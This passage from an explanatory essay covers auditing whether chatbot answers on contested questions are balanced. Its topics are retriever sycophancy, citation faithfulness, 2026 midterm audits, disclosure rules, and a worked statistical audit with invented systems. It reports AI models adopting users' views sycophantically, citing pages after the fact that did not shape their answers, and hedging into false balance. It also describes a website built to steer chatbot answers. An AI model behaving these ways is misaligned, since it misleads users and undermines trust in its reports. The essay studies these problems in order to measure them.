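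The difference between users and documents almost vanished when the claims were worded more naturally to fit the question: the ratio was 0.97 for everyday questions and 0.99 for mathematics. The label "document" may therefore matter much less in a real conversation than in an experiment with one-sentence templates.

Most of the models were easy to mislead from either direction. When they had the right answer and one source asserted a wrong one, they kept the right answer only 31% to 41% of the time on average. After training on examples with mixed claims, Qwen3 8B resisted 67% of wrong claims, up from 18%, but its acceptance of helpful corrections fell from 92% to 65%.

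Li and colleagues used questions with known answers, so we can't apply their ratios to tuition. But their study gives a reason to test the user and the documents together. A model that follows a supportive user when it has no documents might stop doing so once it has read five pages. A test without documents would then overestimate the user's effect in a system with search.

### Slanted questions bring back slanted documents

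The user can also influence the answer through the search. *Retriever sycophancy* is the tendency of search software to return documents that share the slant of the query. *Open-World Evaluation for Retrieving Diverse Perspectives* (2024) tested this by searching Wikipedia with opposing statements, such as that ChatGPT will do more harm than good and that it will do more good than harm. Every retrieval program tested returned more supporting documents in its top five results for a supporting statement than for an opposing one.

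The study measured the lean of the results as (p − n)/p, where p is the share of supporting documents and n the share of opposing ones. This formula treats the two sides unequally. Four supporting documents and one opposing document give 0.75, but the reverse gives −3. Dividing by p + n instead gives 0.6 and −0.6, which are easier to interpret. The choice of formula doesn't change the direction of the finding.

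Retrieval programs do this because they look for text that resembles the query. *FVA-RAG* (2025) gives the example of someone asking about the health benefits of eating glass. A program that matches meaning may return satire or debunked myths that contain the right words, and a model may treat them as support. *Beyond Semantic Relevance* (2026) points out that most methods for making retrieval more reliable assume the user's intent is neutral, so they remove irrelevant pages but keep relevant ones that repeat the user's bias.

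Models that write their own search queries can add to the problem. In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) gave models a search tool and asked them about invented people and events, so the models couldn't rely on what they had learned in training. In one condition, the user suggested a wrong answer, said they were unsure and asked the model to check.

This polite guess had a large effect on two OpenAI models. The share of runs in which GPT-5.6 Luna retrieved any document supporting the right answer fell by 55.5 percentage points, and its accuracy fell by 43.5. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the falls were 41 and 42 points. The researchers detected no effect on retrieval or accuracy in Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 or Opus 5. Claude Haiku 4.5 found and opened the contrary evidence about as often as before, but its accuracy still fell by 15 points, so a user's guess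 can lower accuracy even when it doesn't impair the search.

The search tool ranked documents by keywords, so a model that repeated the name in the user's guess would get pages containing that name. Xiao and Yu can't tell how much of the effect came from this, and they note that the results could reflect trust in the user, confirmation bias or sycophancy. The cause matters less to someone trying to explain a balanced answer, because in each case the user's view changed which documents the model retrieved.

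A chatbot's answer can reflect both its sources and the user's view. Suppose a supporter and an opponent of free tuition ask the same question, each adding their own view, and the chatbot's searches return different pages. A tester can save both sets of pages and pair each set with each user's prompt to separate the effect of the pages from that of the user's view.

| | Pages from the supporter's search | Pages from the opponent's search |
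|---|---|---|
| Supporter asks | +0.5 | -0.3 |
| Opponent asks | +0.3 | -0.5 |

With live search, the supporter gets +0.5 and the opponent gets -0.5, so user responsiveness appears to be 0.5. With either set of pages held fixed, it's only 0.1. The remaining 0.4 comes from the difference between the pages. A tester who looked only at the answers and their citations would see answers that seem to summarize their sources faithfully, with no sign that the user's opinion had helped to select those sources.

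A chatbot's answer could be balanced because the user asked for "arguments for and against free tuition" and the search returned pages on both sides.

### Why a hedging habit passes the test

A chatbot could tell everyone that there are good arguments on both sides, whether the question is about tuition or about vaccines and autism. Supporters, opponents and users who state no view would all get a stance of 0, so its user responsiveness would be 0. It would get a perfect score on a sycophancy test, even though its answer about vaccines is false balance.

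The source and knowledge explanations also predict a score near 0, so a low score is evidence against the approval explanation but doesn't favour any of the other three. The evidence against approval is limited too, because a model can be open to influence that isn't strong enough to change a firm answer.

Attempts to reduce sycophancy could strengthen a hedging habit. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward when an answer endorses a user's false belief. An answer that neither endorses nor corrects the belief would avoid the penalty. If raters also dislike being contradicted, that answer could get a higher reward than a correction, and training would then reduce sycophancy by making the model vaguer.

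## What a system must disclose about retrieval

Someone who asks a chatbot whether university should be free sees an answer and perhaps four links. To find out whether the answer's balance came from its sources, an outsider needs a record of what happened between the question and the answer. The table lists what that record should contain.

| Item | Question it settles |
|---|---|
| System prompt | Did the developer tell the model to be neutral? |
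| Whether a search ran | Could retrieved documents have affected the answer at all? |
| Search queries | Did the model look for both sides, or only for the user's side? |
| Results returned | What mix of stances did the search engine offer? |
| Pages opened | Did the model's choice of pages change that mix? |
| Passages placed in the input | What was the source balance? |
| Documents cited | Do the links that the reader sees represent the passages that the model had? |

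If no search ran, retrieved documents can't explain an answer's balance. Switching search on doesn't guarantee that the system uses it. *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (Strauss, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examined 13,929 answers that search-enabled models gave to real users in March and April 2025. The logs listed no web pages for 15.6% of the answers, including 34% of Gemini's and 24% of GPT-4o's.

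The queries matter because a model can't retrieve what it doesn't look for. Miyazaki and Thompson (2026), in *Inside AI's election news diet*, asked five models about each of the 35 US Senate races every day for 18 days before the November 2026 election. Claude looked up polls for 30% of its answers and the candidates' positions for 6%, while GPT and Gemini mostly searched for positions. If one of Claude's answers contained little about a candidate's policies, that was probably because of what Claude searched for, not because there were too few web pages about them.

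A system needs to list its search results, opened pages, selected passages and citations separately, because the balance of views can change at each step. Suppose a search on tuition returns ten pages in favour and ten against. The model opens six in favour and two against, and the software then selects nine passages in favour and one against. The answer cites one page from each side. On a scale from −1 (against) to +1 (in favour), the search results and the citations both average 0, but the passages the model used to write its answer average +0.8.

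The record should also include the text of the passages, because web pages change. In October 2026, the firm Wedgewood Polls admitted fabricating survey data. According to Innovating for the Public Good's *FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS* (2026), the firm's numbers had already appeared in chatbots' answers about 15 races. A poll-averaging website then removed 17 of the firm's polls, so anyone who followed a link there afterwards would have seen different averages from the ones a chatbot could have read a week earlier.

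The record needs the system prompt too, since an instruction to be neutral can look just like a trained habit.

### What leading products show

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic describe search tools in their developer documentation that reveal more than their apps usually do. OpenAI's tool can return the model's queries, the pages it opened and every address it consulted, which may be more than the answer cites. Google's tool for Gemini returns the queries, the pages that the answer drew on, and a map linking parts of the answer to those pages. Anthropic's tool returns the queries and search results but encrypts the page text, so a customer can read only the short quotations attached to citations.

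None of these three search tools gives the customer a full, readable copy of the passages in the model's input. An outsider can download the pages and score their stances, but has to guess which parts the model received. On a long page that presents both sides, that guess could determine the result.

Companies also vary in how much they disclose about their instructions. Anthropic publishes the system prompts for its own Claude apps. OpenAI publishes its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave but isn't the text that ChatGPT receives. A business that builds a chatbot on either company's model adds its own instructions, which it has no general duty to publish.

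A log can also be incomplete. In Strauss and colleagues' data, GPT-4o seemed to cite nearly every page it visited, but 7% of its citations didn't appear in its log. Strauss and colleagues suspect that OpenAI removed uncited pages from the log before releasing it, although the model might have generated some addresses from its training. They recommend a standard record for all providers, with a permanent identifier for each document, so that outsiders can trace the document from search to citation.

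Records from developer tools may not match what the public sees, because an app can add its own system prompt, the user's location and memories of earlier conversations. An auditor who wants to explain an answer in ChatGPT needs the record for that answer, not for a similar one from a developer tool.

### Pages that a system retrieves but doesn't cite

Strauss and colleagues define the *attribution gap* as the number of relevant pages in an answer's search log minus the number of pages the answer cites. The table gives the median for each family of models.

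| Model family | Pages in the log | Pages cited | Attribution gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemini | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Perplexity's Sonar | 10 | 5 | 5 |

Gemini gave no clickable citation in 92% of its answers. A typical Sonar answer left five of the ten logged pages uncited, and those five could all have been on one side of a debate. These figures are for 2025 models, and Google and the other companies have changed their products since, so the general pattern is more useful than the exact numbers.

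The researchers call this gap exploitation because publishers get no credit for pages that the systems use. The researchers assume that every logged page was relevant and that the model drew on it, but the logs don't show this. A model may read a page that contains nothing useful. A gap of five is a reason to examine five more pages, but it doesn't show that any of them shaped the answer.

Some systems list sources that the text never cites. A long list can make an answer look better supported than it is. In their review of earlier research, Zhang and colleagues note that the number and type of citations strongly influence users even when the attributions are wrong.

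### Correct citations and faithful citations

A citation is *correct* if the cited page supports the sentence it is attached to. In 2023, Liu, Zhang and Liang tested four generative search engines in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*. The engines' citations fully supported only 51.5% of the generated sentences, and 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they were attached to. People still quote the 51.5% figure, but none of those systems exists in the same form today.

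*Cited but Not Verified* (2026) gives more recent figures for 14 models that wrote research reports with citations. For 12 of them, the links worked more than 94% of the time. But the share of claims that passed a check against the cited page ranged from 24% for an open model, OSS-120B, to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5. These shares are more comparable to the 74.5% figure from 2023 than to the 51.5% one, because they cover only claims that have a citation. The tasks differ too much to conclude that citations have barely improved, but even the best of these models often cited pages that didn't support its claims.

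A correct citation can still mislead someone who wants to know where an answer came from. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) defines a citation as *faithful* only if the system retrieved the document and the document both supports the statement and causally affected it. The paper uses *post-rationalization* for cases where a model answers from memory and then cites a page that agrees.

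A cited page is less likely to have shaped the answer when the system adds citations after writing the text than when the model writes them along with it. If the system searched for the pages only after writing the answer, they can't have shaped it. The record should therefore show at which step the system added its citations.

Post-rationalization could make balance that comes from a trained habit look as if it came from varied sources. Suppose a model has learned to give two sides on anything controversial. It writes a paragraph for free tuition and one against it from parametric knowledge, then cites one retrieved page for each. Every citation may be correct, and a reader would reasonably, but wrongly, conclude that the sources produced the balance.

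Wallat and colleagues looked for evidence of this in Command R+, a model that the company Cohere trained to give cited answers.

1. The model answered a question using five Wikipedia passages and cited them.
2. The researchers took a short phrase from the answer, such as "Emperor penguin", and added it to a passage that the model hadn't cited for that statement.
3. They asked the question again and checked whether the model now cited the altered passage.

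The altered passage contained the phrase but no new evidence. When the original statement reappeared, the model cited the altered passage 12% of the time if it came from a random document, 57% if it was relevant but hadn't been cited before, and 55% if the model had already cited it for something else.

The 55% is hard to interpret, because a model that already cites a passage for one sentence may cite it again even without an added phrase. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment with a control in which they added nothing. They used a much smaller model, Qwen2.5 7B, and checked whether it cited the altered passage for the same claim. Adding four words to relevant passages that the model hadn't cited led it to cite them for 9% to 15% of claims on three Wikipedia-based question sets, and for 3% on a set based on other web pages.

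In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited a passage about Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, although the passage about Ledger was still available.

These rates are far below 57%, partly because the models differ and partly because Khan and Bhuyan counted every claim, including those where the added words didn't reappear. Their experiment shows how often a few matching words can lead a model to cite an altered passage. It doesn't quite support their conclusion that roughly one citation in seven is unfaithful on the Wikipedia questions, because it doesn't measure how often citations are unfaithful when nobody has altered a passage. The model might have taken the answer from the passage about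 Ledger and then cited the wrong one.

Training a model to find correct answers didn't solve the problem. Khan and Bhuyan tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model by rewarding correct final answers. Two followed the added words about as often as the original model, and the third slightly more often. The study could probably have detected a change of seven percentage points or more. The results make sense because rewarding only the answer gives the model no reason to cite the passage it used.

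Leave-one-out attribution is a more direct test of faithfulness, but it requires the original passages, and a list of links doesn't contain them.

### One-sided answers to debate questions

*DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) audited nine public systems, including *deep research* products, which search repeatedly and write long reports. The researchers couldn't get everything they needed from the companies' developer tools, so they wrote scripts to collect the answers, citations and source links from the products' web pages. In August 2025, they collected answers to 168 debate questions and 135 questions from experts.

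The audit counts an answer to a debate question as one-sided unless it contains at least one statement for each side. It counts an answer as overconfident if it is one-sided and its tone gets the highest of five confidence ratings. The table shows the results for six of the systems.

| System | One-sided | Overconfident | Listed sources never cited | Relevant statements that no listed source supports |
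|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 54.7% | 15.2% | 0% | 12.5% |
| GPT-5 with search | 69.7% | 16.4% | 51.7% | 58.9% |
| YouChat deep research | 63.1% | 19.6% | 66.3% | 74.6% |
| Perplexity deep research | 63.1% | 5.6% | 57.5% | 97.5% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 94.8% | 0% | 32.6% | 90.2% |
| Gemini deep research | 80.1% | 11.2% | 14.5% | 53.6% |

Copilot covered only one side in almost every answer, but never in the most confident tone. Someone who went by how modest an answer sounds would have judged its answers more balanced than they were.

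The debate questions in the audit were leading, such as why alternative energy can't effectively replace fossil fuels, so these systems may give more balanced answers to neutral questions. The audit's questions tested whether a system would add the other side when the user had asked for only one. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues interpret the one-sidedness as sycophancy, but a slanted question can also lead to a slanted search. The model could have faithfully followed one-sided results from queries that repeated the user's premise, or it could have left out a side that the results contained. The audit can't distinguish these cases, because the researchers could see the sources each product listed but not its queries or the passages in its input.

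Long answers also qualify as balanced more easily under this measure, because one dissenting statement is enough. GPT-5 deep research averaged 142 statements per answer, yet more than half of its answers didn't qualify.

The figures for unsupported statements are less reliable. A model judged whether each source supported each statement, and its judgments correlated at only 0.62 with those of human annotators. The researchers also couldn't read about 15% of the pages, some of them behind paywalls, so any statement supported only by one of those pages would count as unsupported. Perplexity's 97.5% is especially hard to reconcile with its 58% citation accuracy, unless most of the accurate citations belonged to statements that the judge considered irrelevant.

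### The 2026 midterm audits

The US midterm elections in November 2026 led to several large audits of what chatbots cite. In September, *Politico* published one by analysts at NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. It covered partisan websites that look like local newspapers, which critics call "pink slime". According to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026), the analysts collected 168 answers from seven chatbots to prompts involving six left-leaning and six right-leaning sites. Of these, 48.2% cited at least one such site, and only one answer identified a cited site as partisan.

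The rates ranged from 70.8% for ChatGPT to 29.2% for Grok. But each chatbot gave only 24 answers, so a single answer changes its rate by about four percentage points. Copilot (54.2%) and Claude (50%) differed by one answer. The prompts involved particular partisan sites, so the audit doesn't measure how often such sites appear in answers to ordinary election questions. NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in the problem, since it sells a browser extension that shows its ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini.

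A record of web addresses isn't enough unless someone also identifies who publishes the pages. Novaknown names two of the sites, The Alaska Independent and The Alaska Navigator. American Independent Media is behind the first, and One Nation, a group aligned with the Republicans, is behind the second. A chatbot that cited both would seem to have consulted two local papers with different views, and their stances might even balance, but the reader would be getting material from two political organisations.

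Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of the answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. The gap could come from a bias in the models or from the progressive networks publishing much more often during the period, as NewsGuard noted. To tell these explanations apart, we'd need the search results, including the partisan pages that the models retrieved but didn't cite.

Chatbots can avoid citing websites that pretend to be local news. Huo (2026), in *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*, reports that ChatGPT picked up a group of websites of unknown origin that targeted key House races, while Google's products avoided promoting them.

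Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG), a nonprofit, commissioned a much larger audit. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) gives interim results for 151,872 answers and 1,571,181 citations from seven AI products, covering 63 competitive races. Local and regional news made up 17% of the citations, national news 10.8% and campaign websites 4.6%.

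The mix of cited sources depended heavily on the question. When researchers asked about common attacks on Democratic candidates, reference sites such as Wikipedia fell from 18% to 4% of citations. Local news rose to 31%, and partisan outlets reached 8.3%. Gardner attributes the shift to the questions, since it didn't depend on which product answered. This fits the earlier finding that systems retrieve different documents when questions are slanted. The audit didn't include matching attacks on Republicans.

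IFPG's 8.3% is a share of citations, while NewsGuard's 48.2% is a share of answers. IFPG's answers had about ten citations each. If each citation had an 8.3% chance of being partisan, independently of the others, about 58% of answers would contain at least one partisan citation. This shows only that the two figures are compatible, because the audits defined partisan sites differently and partisan citations probably cluster in certain answers.

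IFPG also checked accuracy. In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote contained a wrong or outdated fact, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for example about a deadline. One in three of Claude's voting answers was wrong or outdated, compared with one in ten of ChatGPT's. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), which summarises NPR's coverage, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings. Anthropic writes in *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) that its safeguards pointed people to reliable sources.

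Both accounts could be right, because an answer can link to a reliable page and still give an old date. In one of IFPG's examples, Claude gave voter registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones. If the retrieved passages included the correct deadlines, the model misread them or didn't use them. If they didn't, the search failed, and the model may have relied on its training instead. An outsider who has only the answer and its links can't tell which happened, but Anthropic could settle the question by releasing the passages.

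Chatbots did better in a test by NPR and NewsGuard. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports that popular chatbots mostly debunked false claims spread by other countries, and were less likely than search engines to repeat them uncritically. The AI summaries above search results did worse. A chatbot can therefore correct bad sources as well as pass them on, so a good audit has to compare the answer with the retrieved passages instead of just counting suspicious links.

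### Rules on neutrality and disclosure

The main federal rule on neutral answers in the United States is President Trump's July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which requires agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. The first, truth-seeking, includes acknowledging uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, requires models to be nonpartisan and bars developers from deliberately building in ideological judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

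The order lets companies demonstrate neutrality by disclosing system prompts, specifications or evaluations. The White House budget office followed it with guidance in December 2025 and gave agencies until March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. Agencies must obtain at least a policy on acceptable use, a summary document about the model or system, guidance for users, and a way to report bad outputs. They can also ask for more, such as information about system prompts and test results.

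None of the minimum items would show what a system retrieved for a particular answer. A model could sound neutral on every test, have a published system prompt requiring balance, and still answer from ten pages that all favored one side. The order also doesn't regulate the chatbots that companies offer to the public.

European law requires more disclosure, but mostly about things other than retrieval. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, including the web domains that contributed most. This helps people studying parametric knowledge. Since August 2026, the Act has also required chatbots to tell people that they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious. Neither duty covers the queries or passages behind an answer.

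The EU's Digital Services Act comes closer to requiring disclosure about retrieval. The largest online platforms and search engines must undergo independent audits every year. Since October 2025, approved researchers have also been able to request non-public data from these companies to study systemic risks, including risks to elections. These rules apply to Google Search and Bing, so a researcher could try to request retrieval records for the AI answers in those services. They apply to a standalone chatbot only if the European Commission designates it or its search function.

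### The case against full disclosure

Companies have good reasons not to publish everything. The most serious is that publishers could use the records to manipulate answers. *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude* (Werdmuller, 2026) describes the Ballot Brief, a website that one person built with AI to influence what chatbots tell voters. In tests by *The Washington Post*, ChatGPT cited it in 22% of its election answers and Copilot in 75%. Claude at first relied on established voter guides from nonprofits, but frequently linked to the Ballot Brief in the second round of tests.

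Access to every query, rejected page and relevance score would make it easier for the site's owner to write pages that chatbots select. But the site succeeded without them, and journalists could measure its influence because the chatbots showed their citations. Secrecy about retrieval therefore only partly protects against manipulation, and also makes it harder to detect. A reasonable compromise is to show users the queries and page addresses behind their own answers but withhold the relevance scores, which would help a manipulator more than a reader.

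Privacy is a strong objection to publishing the records of real conversations. A model may turn a question about tuition into a search that mentions the user's town, income or children, using details from earlier messages. A company could still show users their own records, and give auditors the records for questions the auditors ask themselves. But the auditors' test accounts have no personal history, so auditors would miss some of the ways answers adapt to people. They could study those with records that volunteers agree to share.

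Companies also have trade secrets to protect, since search results for millions of queries might let a competitor imitate a ranking system that took years to build. But an outsider can judge the source balance of one answer without knowing how the system ranked the pages. Copyright is a harder problem because some passages come from paywalled news articles. A company could publish the address of each passage with a *hash*, a short code that is calculated from the text and changes if the text does, and give the text itself only to auditors.

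Full disclosure can also overload users. In the DeepTRACE audit, YouChat's deep research product listed an average of 57 sources per answer. Few people would read that many, let alone the passages and rejected results. For most users, one line would be more useful: "Read ten passages: nine for free tuition, one against. Cited two." Writing that line requires someone to label each passage's stance, and labels can be wrong. Yang and colleagues' classifier, for example, mistook criticism of online voting for opposition to voting machines. The line should therefore link to the full list so that sceptical readers can check the labels.

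Giving the full record only to auditors addresses much of this, and the Digital Services Act provides a precedent. The main drawback is that everyone else has to trust the auditors. NewsGuard sells ratings, IFPG tested attacks on only one party's candidates, and an auditor that a company chooses and pays has reasons to be lenient. Other researchers also can't repeat an analysis of records they aren't allowed to see. Giving several independent groups access and publishing a smaller record that anyone can check would help. Auditors should also compare the answers from their own accounts with those that ordinary users get, in case the company treats the two differently.

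Even a complete retrieval record shows only which documents the model had, not which ones changed its answer. To find that out, auditors would need permission to rerun the same model with the same system prompt and different passages. An outsider can approximate this test now by pasting documents into a model through a developer tool, but the app may use different instructions or arrange the passages differently. The company can run the exact test because it has the model, the prompt and the passages.

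## A worked audit with numbers

Suppose a tester asks three chatbots, A, B and C, whether university should be free. The documents contain mixed views, the tester expresses no view, and all three chatbots give the same two-sided answer. The tester runs the audit below to find out why. The results for A, B and C are invented for illustration.

### The design

The tester chooses 40 questions in three groups:

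- Ten have a settled answer, such as whether vaccines cause autism. The right answer is "yes" for five of them and "no" for the other five.
- Fifteen involve disputed evidence, such as whether birth order influences personality.
- Fifteen involve a conflict of values, such as whether university should be free.

For each question, the tester collects five documents that all support a "yes", five that all oppose it, and a mixed set with two supporting, two opposing and one neutral. The user's message favours "yes", opposes it or states no view. Combining the three document sets with the three kinds of message gives nine conditions, and a tenth has no documents and no stated view. The tester collects five answers in each condition, wording the question differently each time, so 40 questions produce 40 × 10 × 5 = 2,000 answers per system.

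The tester turns off web search and puts the documents into the input in random order. With search on, the user's opinion could change which documents the model finds, as it did for some of the models Xiao and Yu tested. The system prompt stays the same throughout and doesn't ask for neutrality.

Graders score each answer's stance without seeing the documents or the user's opinion, because either might lead them to expect a particular answer. Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026) took a similar precaution in *Advising or Convincing?*, which tested how six models advised users on 220 contested questions. Their graders judged whether a reply reached a verdict without knowing which side the user favoured.

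To count hedges, the tester can start from the word list in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), which includes "may", "perhaps", "likely" and "unclear". The paper's rules match whole words, so "maybe" doesn't also count as "may", and skip any word with "not" or another negation in the three words before it. The tester has to add phrases such as "some argue" and "it depends", which aren't on the list. A 200-word answer with six matches has 3 hedges per 100 words.

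### Results and verdicts

The table shows averages over all 40 questions, except for coverage, which is averaged over the 30 without a settled answer. The user states no view unless the table lists one.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stance with opposing documents | -0.7 | -0.1 | -0.05 |
| Stance with mixed documents | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stance with supporting documents | +0.7 | +0.1 | +0.05 |
| Stance with no documents | +0.3 | 0 | 0 |
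| Stance with mixed documents, user opposed | 0 | 0 | -0.6 |
| Stance with mixed documents, user in favour | 0 | 0 | +0.6 |
| Hedges per 100 words, mixed documents | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Hedges per 100 words, documents that agree | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Coverage with mixed documents | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Coverage with no documents | 40% | 10% | 50% |

Evidence responsiveness is half the difference between the stance with supporting documents and the stance with opposing documents. It is (0.7 − (−0.7)) / 2 = 0.7 for A, 0.1 for B and 0.05 for C. User responsiveness is 0 for A and B, and (0.6 − (−0.6)) / 2 = 0.6 for C.

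**A's balance comes mainly from its documents.** Its stance follows them, and it hedges a third as often when they agree. Without documents, A leans towards "yes" (+0.3), so the mixed documents brought its average to 0. Real models often have a similar lean. When given no arguments, the five models that Triedman and Shmatikov tested on all 107 issues favoured the "pro" side on 58% to 79% of the issues.

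**B has a habit of hedging.** Its answers hardly change with the documents or the user, and it uses 3 hedges per 100 words in every condition, even with no documents. Knowledge from pretraining could also keep its stance near 0, but then B should be able to name arguments on both sides without documents, and it names only 10% of them.

B may still favour a side that its answers don't reveal. Pradhan and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 5 and Muse Glimmer 30B each reached no verdict in about 88% of their replies on public policy. When the researchers forced a choice, Muse took a strong position on 73% of the policy questions and Sonnet on only 4%. A tester who wants to check whether B has a hidden leaning should add a run that forces it to choose.

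C gives both sides to users who state no view and mostly one side to users who state one. Pradhan and colleagues saw strong user effects in three of their six models, and those three largely adopted the user's position on public policy.

A real model that followed users this closely and ignored documents would be more unusual. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) compared how often models changed a factual answer to one suggested by the user or by a source described as trustworthy. Claude Opus 5 switched 21% of the time for users and 27% for sources, while Claude Sonnet 5 switched 78% and 98% of the time. A tester who gets results like C's should therefore check that the documents reached the model.

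The tester should also calculate C's user responsiveness separately for each set of documents. In a test by Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, the user and a trustworthy source supported different wrong answers, and models that changed their answer sided with the source more often than with the user. A real system might therefore follow the user when the documents are mixed but follow the documents when they all contradict the user.

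### Settled questions need their own scores

All three systems average 0 with mixed documents, but A's correct answers cancel out in its average. On the settled questions, A scores +0.6 when the right answer is "yes" and -0.6 when it is "no". To keep these scores from canceling out, the tester reverses the sign when the right answer is "no", so that +1 always means a fully correct answer.

| System | All documents wrong | Mixed documents | All documents right |
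|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.2 | +0.6 | +1.0 |
| B | -0.1 | 0 | +0.1 |
| C | -0.05 | 0 | +0.05 |

Ideally, every column here would be +1, for an evidence responsiveness of 0. A scores 0.4 on these questions and 0.8 on the other 30, for an overall average of 0.7. A is therefore less easily influenced when the facts are settled, but five misleading documents still weaken its answer considerably.

B and C both give false balance to a user who states no opinion. C can do worse, because with mixed documents it scores -0.6 when the user believes the false answer. On tuition, there's no correct stance to compare the answers with, so the tester can report only how they change.

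### How certain are the results?

Another 40 questions would give somewhat different averages. The *standard error* estimates how much an average would typically vary between such samples. If responsiveness varies between questions with a standard deviation of 0.5, the standard error is

0.5 / √40 ≈ 0.08.

In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) multiplies the standard error by 1.96 to get a 95% interval. With only 40 questions, a multiplier of 2.02 is slightly more accurate and gives a margin of about ±0.16.

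| Result | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| A's evidence responsiveness | 0.70 | 0.54 to 0.86 |
| B's evidence responsiveness | 0.10 | -0.06 to 0.26 |
| C's user responsiveness | 0.60 | 0.44 to 0.76 |

A standard deviation of 0.5 is a cautious assumption, because it couldn't be much higher if every question's responsiveness were between 0 and 1. When Yang and colleagues replaced one-sided documents with a balanced set and added a balancing instruction, the average stance changed by 0.350 (95% interval 0.232 to 0.466). For roughly 205 questions, that interval implies a standard deviation of about 0.43 for half the change, which is close to the assumed 0.5.

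A's answers clearly depend on its documents more than B's do, but the audit doesn't prove that B's answers are unaffected by them. Suppose the tester decided beforehand that a responsiveness below 0.2 would be negligible. B's interval extends to 0.26, so B doesn't meet this standard. With the same standard deviation and estimate, about 100 questions would narrow the interval to 0.1 on either side, just enough for B to meet it.

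Collecting more answers to the same questions can't replace adding questions. The five answers per condition reduce random variation, but treating them as answers to 200 separate questions would give a standard error of 0.035, less than half the correct value. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) also distinguishes variation between repeated answers from variation between questions. In one of Miller's examples, collecting six answers per question instead of one reduces the variance by five-ninths, and no number of repeats could reduce it by more than two-thirds.

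The 40 questions also need to be reasonably independent. If there were five questions on each of eight topics, and results within a topic were always identical, the tester would effectively have only eight questions, and the interval would be about 0.42 on either side. Miller found that accounting for related questions tripled the standard error on one reading test.

The groups are smaller still, so their results are less certain. For the ten settled questions, the same standard deviation gives an interval of about ±0.36. Simple formulas can also fail badly for yes-or-no results. If A took the right side on all ten, the usual formula would give an interval from 100% to 100%, as if no error were possible. For small samples, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) recommends the *Wilson interval*, which here runs from about 72% to 100%.

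### Errors from the grader

These intervals don't include all the error that an automated grader can add. If the grader scores every answer 0.1 too high, responsiveness doesn't change, because the error cancels in the subtraction. But if it scores answers given with supporting documents too high and answers given with opposing ones too low, it exaggerates responsiveness, and adding questions won't correct this.

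The choice of grader can greatly affect the score. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) analysed a safety test in which differences between three graders accounted for 44% of the variance in the average score, while the wording of their instructions accounted for less than 0.5%. Messing estimated that using three graders and three versions of the instructions would cut the standard error by 49% compared with one of each.

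A grader can agree with people on nearly every answer and still slightly favour one condition, so high agreement doesn't solve the problem. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) simulated tests on ratings such as 1 to 5. For many measures of agreement, the risk of a false finding was highest when agreement was about 0.80 to 0.90, which researchers often call "almost perfect".

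Arawjo recommends using human scores to correct the automated grader's. Suppose the grader gives B an evidence responsiveness of 0.10 across all 40 questions. People then score the answers to 20 of those questions, chosen at random, and the grader's result for these 20 is 0.08 higher than theirs. The corrected estimate is 0.10 − 0.08 = 0.02. The correction adds uncertainty, and Arawjo's software requires at least 50 scored items to apply it, which is a good reason to use more than 40 questions.

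*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes two further checks that would help here. One is to compare two samples from the same model under the same conditions, where the true difference is zero. If two batches of B's answers to mixed documents differ by as much as B's answers to opposing and supporting documents do, B's score of 0.1 can't be distinguished from sampling noise. The other is to include a case with a known effect, such as a system told to agree with whatever the documents support. If the audit gives that system a low score, something is wrong with the documents or the grader.

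### Other ways the audit can go wrong

**The grader counts hedges as coverage.** If the tester measured coverage with the hedging scale from the Paired Prompts test, which *Jagged Judges* (2026) reproduces, B would score well for its caveats alone. To check for this, the tester can add "experts disagree" to each paragraph of an answer that names only one argument. If the answer's coverage score rises, the grader is measuring tone.

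**The scale is too coarse.** In Cheon's study, a 0-to-3 scale missed shifts that showed up in counts of assertive phrases. If scores hardly vary between conditions, the tester should have graders compare pairs of answers directly.

**The documents differ in quality as well as stance.** Suppose the supporting documents are detailed studies and the opposing ones are short blog posts. A's stance might then be +0.9 with the studies but only -0.3 with the blog posts. A's own lean could also cause this imbalance, but a stance of 0 with no documents would suggest that the documents caused it.

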